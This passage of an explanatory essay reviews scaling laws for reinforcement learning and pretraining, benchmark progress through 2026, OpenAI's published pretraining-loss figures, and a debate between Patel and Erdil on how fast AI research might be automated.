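R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000. DeepSeek had used 100,000 GPU-hours, on a different type of chip, for R1-Zero's RL, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

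The best recipe had a B of about 2 and a ceiling of 61%. Under the formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain multiplies (C/C_mid)ᴮ by 16, which takes four times as much compute when B = 2. Ord's figure for going from 20% to 80% accuracy was 10,000 times as much. The two figures measure different things, because Khatri and colleagues kept one model and one set of problems, and their 20% and 80% are shares of the gain below that model's ceiling. OpenAI's charts cover a much wider range of accuracy, and OpenAI hasn't said what else changed along the way.

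So for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, RL reaches diminishing returns quickly, and further progress depends on raising A. Calculating the final token probabilities at higher numerical precision raised an early recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level, as did larger batches. The biggest gain came from starting with a better model. A larger Llama 4 model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

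Some methods that did best with small compute budgets lost to others with large ones, so short academic runs may be a poor guide to the limits of RL. The law covers only problems of the kind the model trained on. It also describes average success per attempt, so a high ceiling on that average could still come from sharpening.

### A joint law for pretraining and RL

The sixfold saving from a larger model suggests that the two halves of the recipe can't be priced separately. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured them together, using chess because it is cheap enough to repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models on up to 52 billion tokens of human games, then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before moving. RL followed on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the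 solution was right. Their law comes from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − 20).

R is the first-attempt success rate on puzzles of medium difficulty, and C_RL is the RL compute in arithmetic operations. L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The 20 means that f(L) gives the success rate after 10²⁰ operations of RL. Shen and colleagues fitted it as

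f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · exp(−12.85 L).

A model with a pretraining loss of 0.55 would solve 14% of these puzzles after that much RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 would solve 24%. The second function, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It is linear in log T and log N, and ten times as many pretraining tokens raise it by about 1.7 percentage points. Better pretraining therefore raises both the starting point for RL and the gain from adding RL compute.

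Splitting a budget also requires knowing the compute used per token, which is about 6N operations in pretraining and about 10N in RL. The RL operations consist of 2N to write the token, 2N to compare it with a reference model and 6N to learn from it. Shen and colleagues searched over possible splits and found that the best share for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The table applies those shares to two round budgets, ignoring the small amount of compute used for SFT.

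| Total budget (operations) | Parameters | RL share | Pretraining tokens | RL tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 20% | 2.7 billion | 0.4 billion |
| 10²⁰ | 680 million | 28% | 17.6 billion | 4.1 billion |

In the first row, pretraining gets 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, enough for 2.7 billion tokens at 6 × 50 million operations per token. The remaining 2 × 10¹⁷ operations are enough for 0.4 billion tokens of rollouts at 10 × 50 million operations per token. When the budget grows a hundredfold, RL compute grows 140-fold and pretraining compute 90-fold. RL's share grows because pretraining loss approaches a floor, while the fitted gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute stays the same or rises.

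A fixed gain per tenfold increase can't last forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles, and Shen and colleagues describe the law as a local approximation. Moderate departures from the best split reduce performance only slightly. When they left the largest model out of the fit, the law predicted that model's results about three times less accurately, which is a poor sign for extrapolating to models thousands of times larger. They did find the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, where longer pretraining predicted both higher performance after RL and faster improvement.

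The experiment also adds evidence to the dispute about sharpening. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong favourites. For the larger models, RL barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did.

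### What the scaling bought

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, does not show the slower progress from compute that Ord's argument implied after 2025. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, AI experts had been too cautious, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had missed by more. Todd himself had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI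 and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July.

These results are stronger evidence against Ord's forecast than against his estimates of how much computing power each gain requires. Those estimates cover the return on adding processors and leave out gains from better algorithms. The benchmark scores reflect both, as well as longer reasoning at run time.

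Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no tools, though it found faster progress on other metrics from around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on conditions like WeirdML's. It also notes that heavier RL, more run-time compute and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of one another, so the timing can't show which of them caused the acceleration.

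Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. He compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Epoch's tests on its own work point the same way. Forecasters underestimated the benchmark scores, but anyone who infers job performance directly from those scores is likely to overestimate what the models can do.

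### Pretraining loss falls faster again

Much of the case that RL was driving recent progress came from the belief that pretraining had stalled. On November 22, OpenAI published evidence that pretraining progress had resumed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's record of pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity. He argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

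The figure is the average loss per token on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of exp(−0.91), or 40%. *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level of loss.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Associated ability |
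|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective chains of reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Not yet known |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about a year at the new one. The usual scaling laws would lead one to expect the decline to slow, since each further fall in loss takes a larger increase in compute and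 data.

There are reasons for caution. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had little held-out data, that a change in how it splits text into tokens may have affected the comparison, and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, doubts the artefact explanation. The sample is also entirely code, so a developer could lower this loss by putting more code into its pretraining data, without a matching gain elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

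### Whose progress was it?

If the data are right, the answer depends on the period. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while its released models improved greatly. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, which is good evidence for the part of the forecast that credits RL. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell steeply. The models behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026 therefore had much better pretraining as well as more RL, and crediting those results mainly to RL overlooks the improvement in pretraining.

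Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had the same pretraining loss. Their scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something that pretraining loss doesn't capture, such as RL, mid-training or longer reasoning. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

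Dividing the credit this way assumes that the contributions are independent. In the chess experiments they weren't entirely, because models with lower pretraining loss improved more from the same increase in RL compute. If language models behave similarly, the fall in pretraining loss during 2026 also made RL compute more effective. RL may in turn improve pretraining, both through synthetic data and through better pretraining algorithms, to which Pachocki says AI has begun to contribute ideas.

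It is still unclear why the capability indices did not jump when the loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article, reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model that predicts text better but gains less from long reasoning could score no higher than the old trend would suggest. The hypothesis comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower the loss, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes, so the loss and the indices measure partly different things.

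### Two views of what comes next

Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted that skills from RL would transfer to ordinary jobs, changed his mind about the pace of AI progress in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly models went from useful assistants in mathematics to solving famous open problems. He expects AI research to follow, and better research would speed up everything else. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

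Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for automating all work is 2040. Erdil had explained much of his reasoning on Patel's podcast in 2025, where he argued that AI progress has depended on growing compute as well as ideas, so a large supply of automated researchers would soon run short of compute to test their ideas.

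The disagreement depends largely on whether AI research resembles mathematics. They are alike in that a computer can check results, since it can calculate pretraining loss and a developer can reward agents for lowering it. But Lean can check a proof with little compute, while testing a training method requires training a model. Agents could run thousands of small tests, as mathematicians' agents try thousands of lemmas. The results from Khatri and colleagues suggest that this is risky, at least for RL, because some methods that do best in small tests do worse than others in large ones. Automating research would still help if agents learned to predict which small results hold up at scale.

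The loss curve may give an early indication of whether Patel or Erdil is right. At the 2026 rate, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.76 to 0.68 in about six months. If it kept falling at that rate through 2027 without a matching rise in compute, that would favour Patel's view, while a plateau until the next much larger training run would favour Erdil's.
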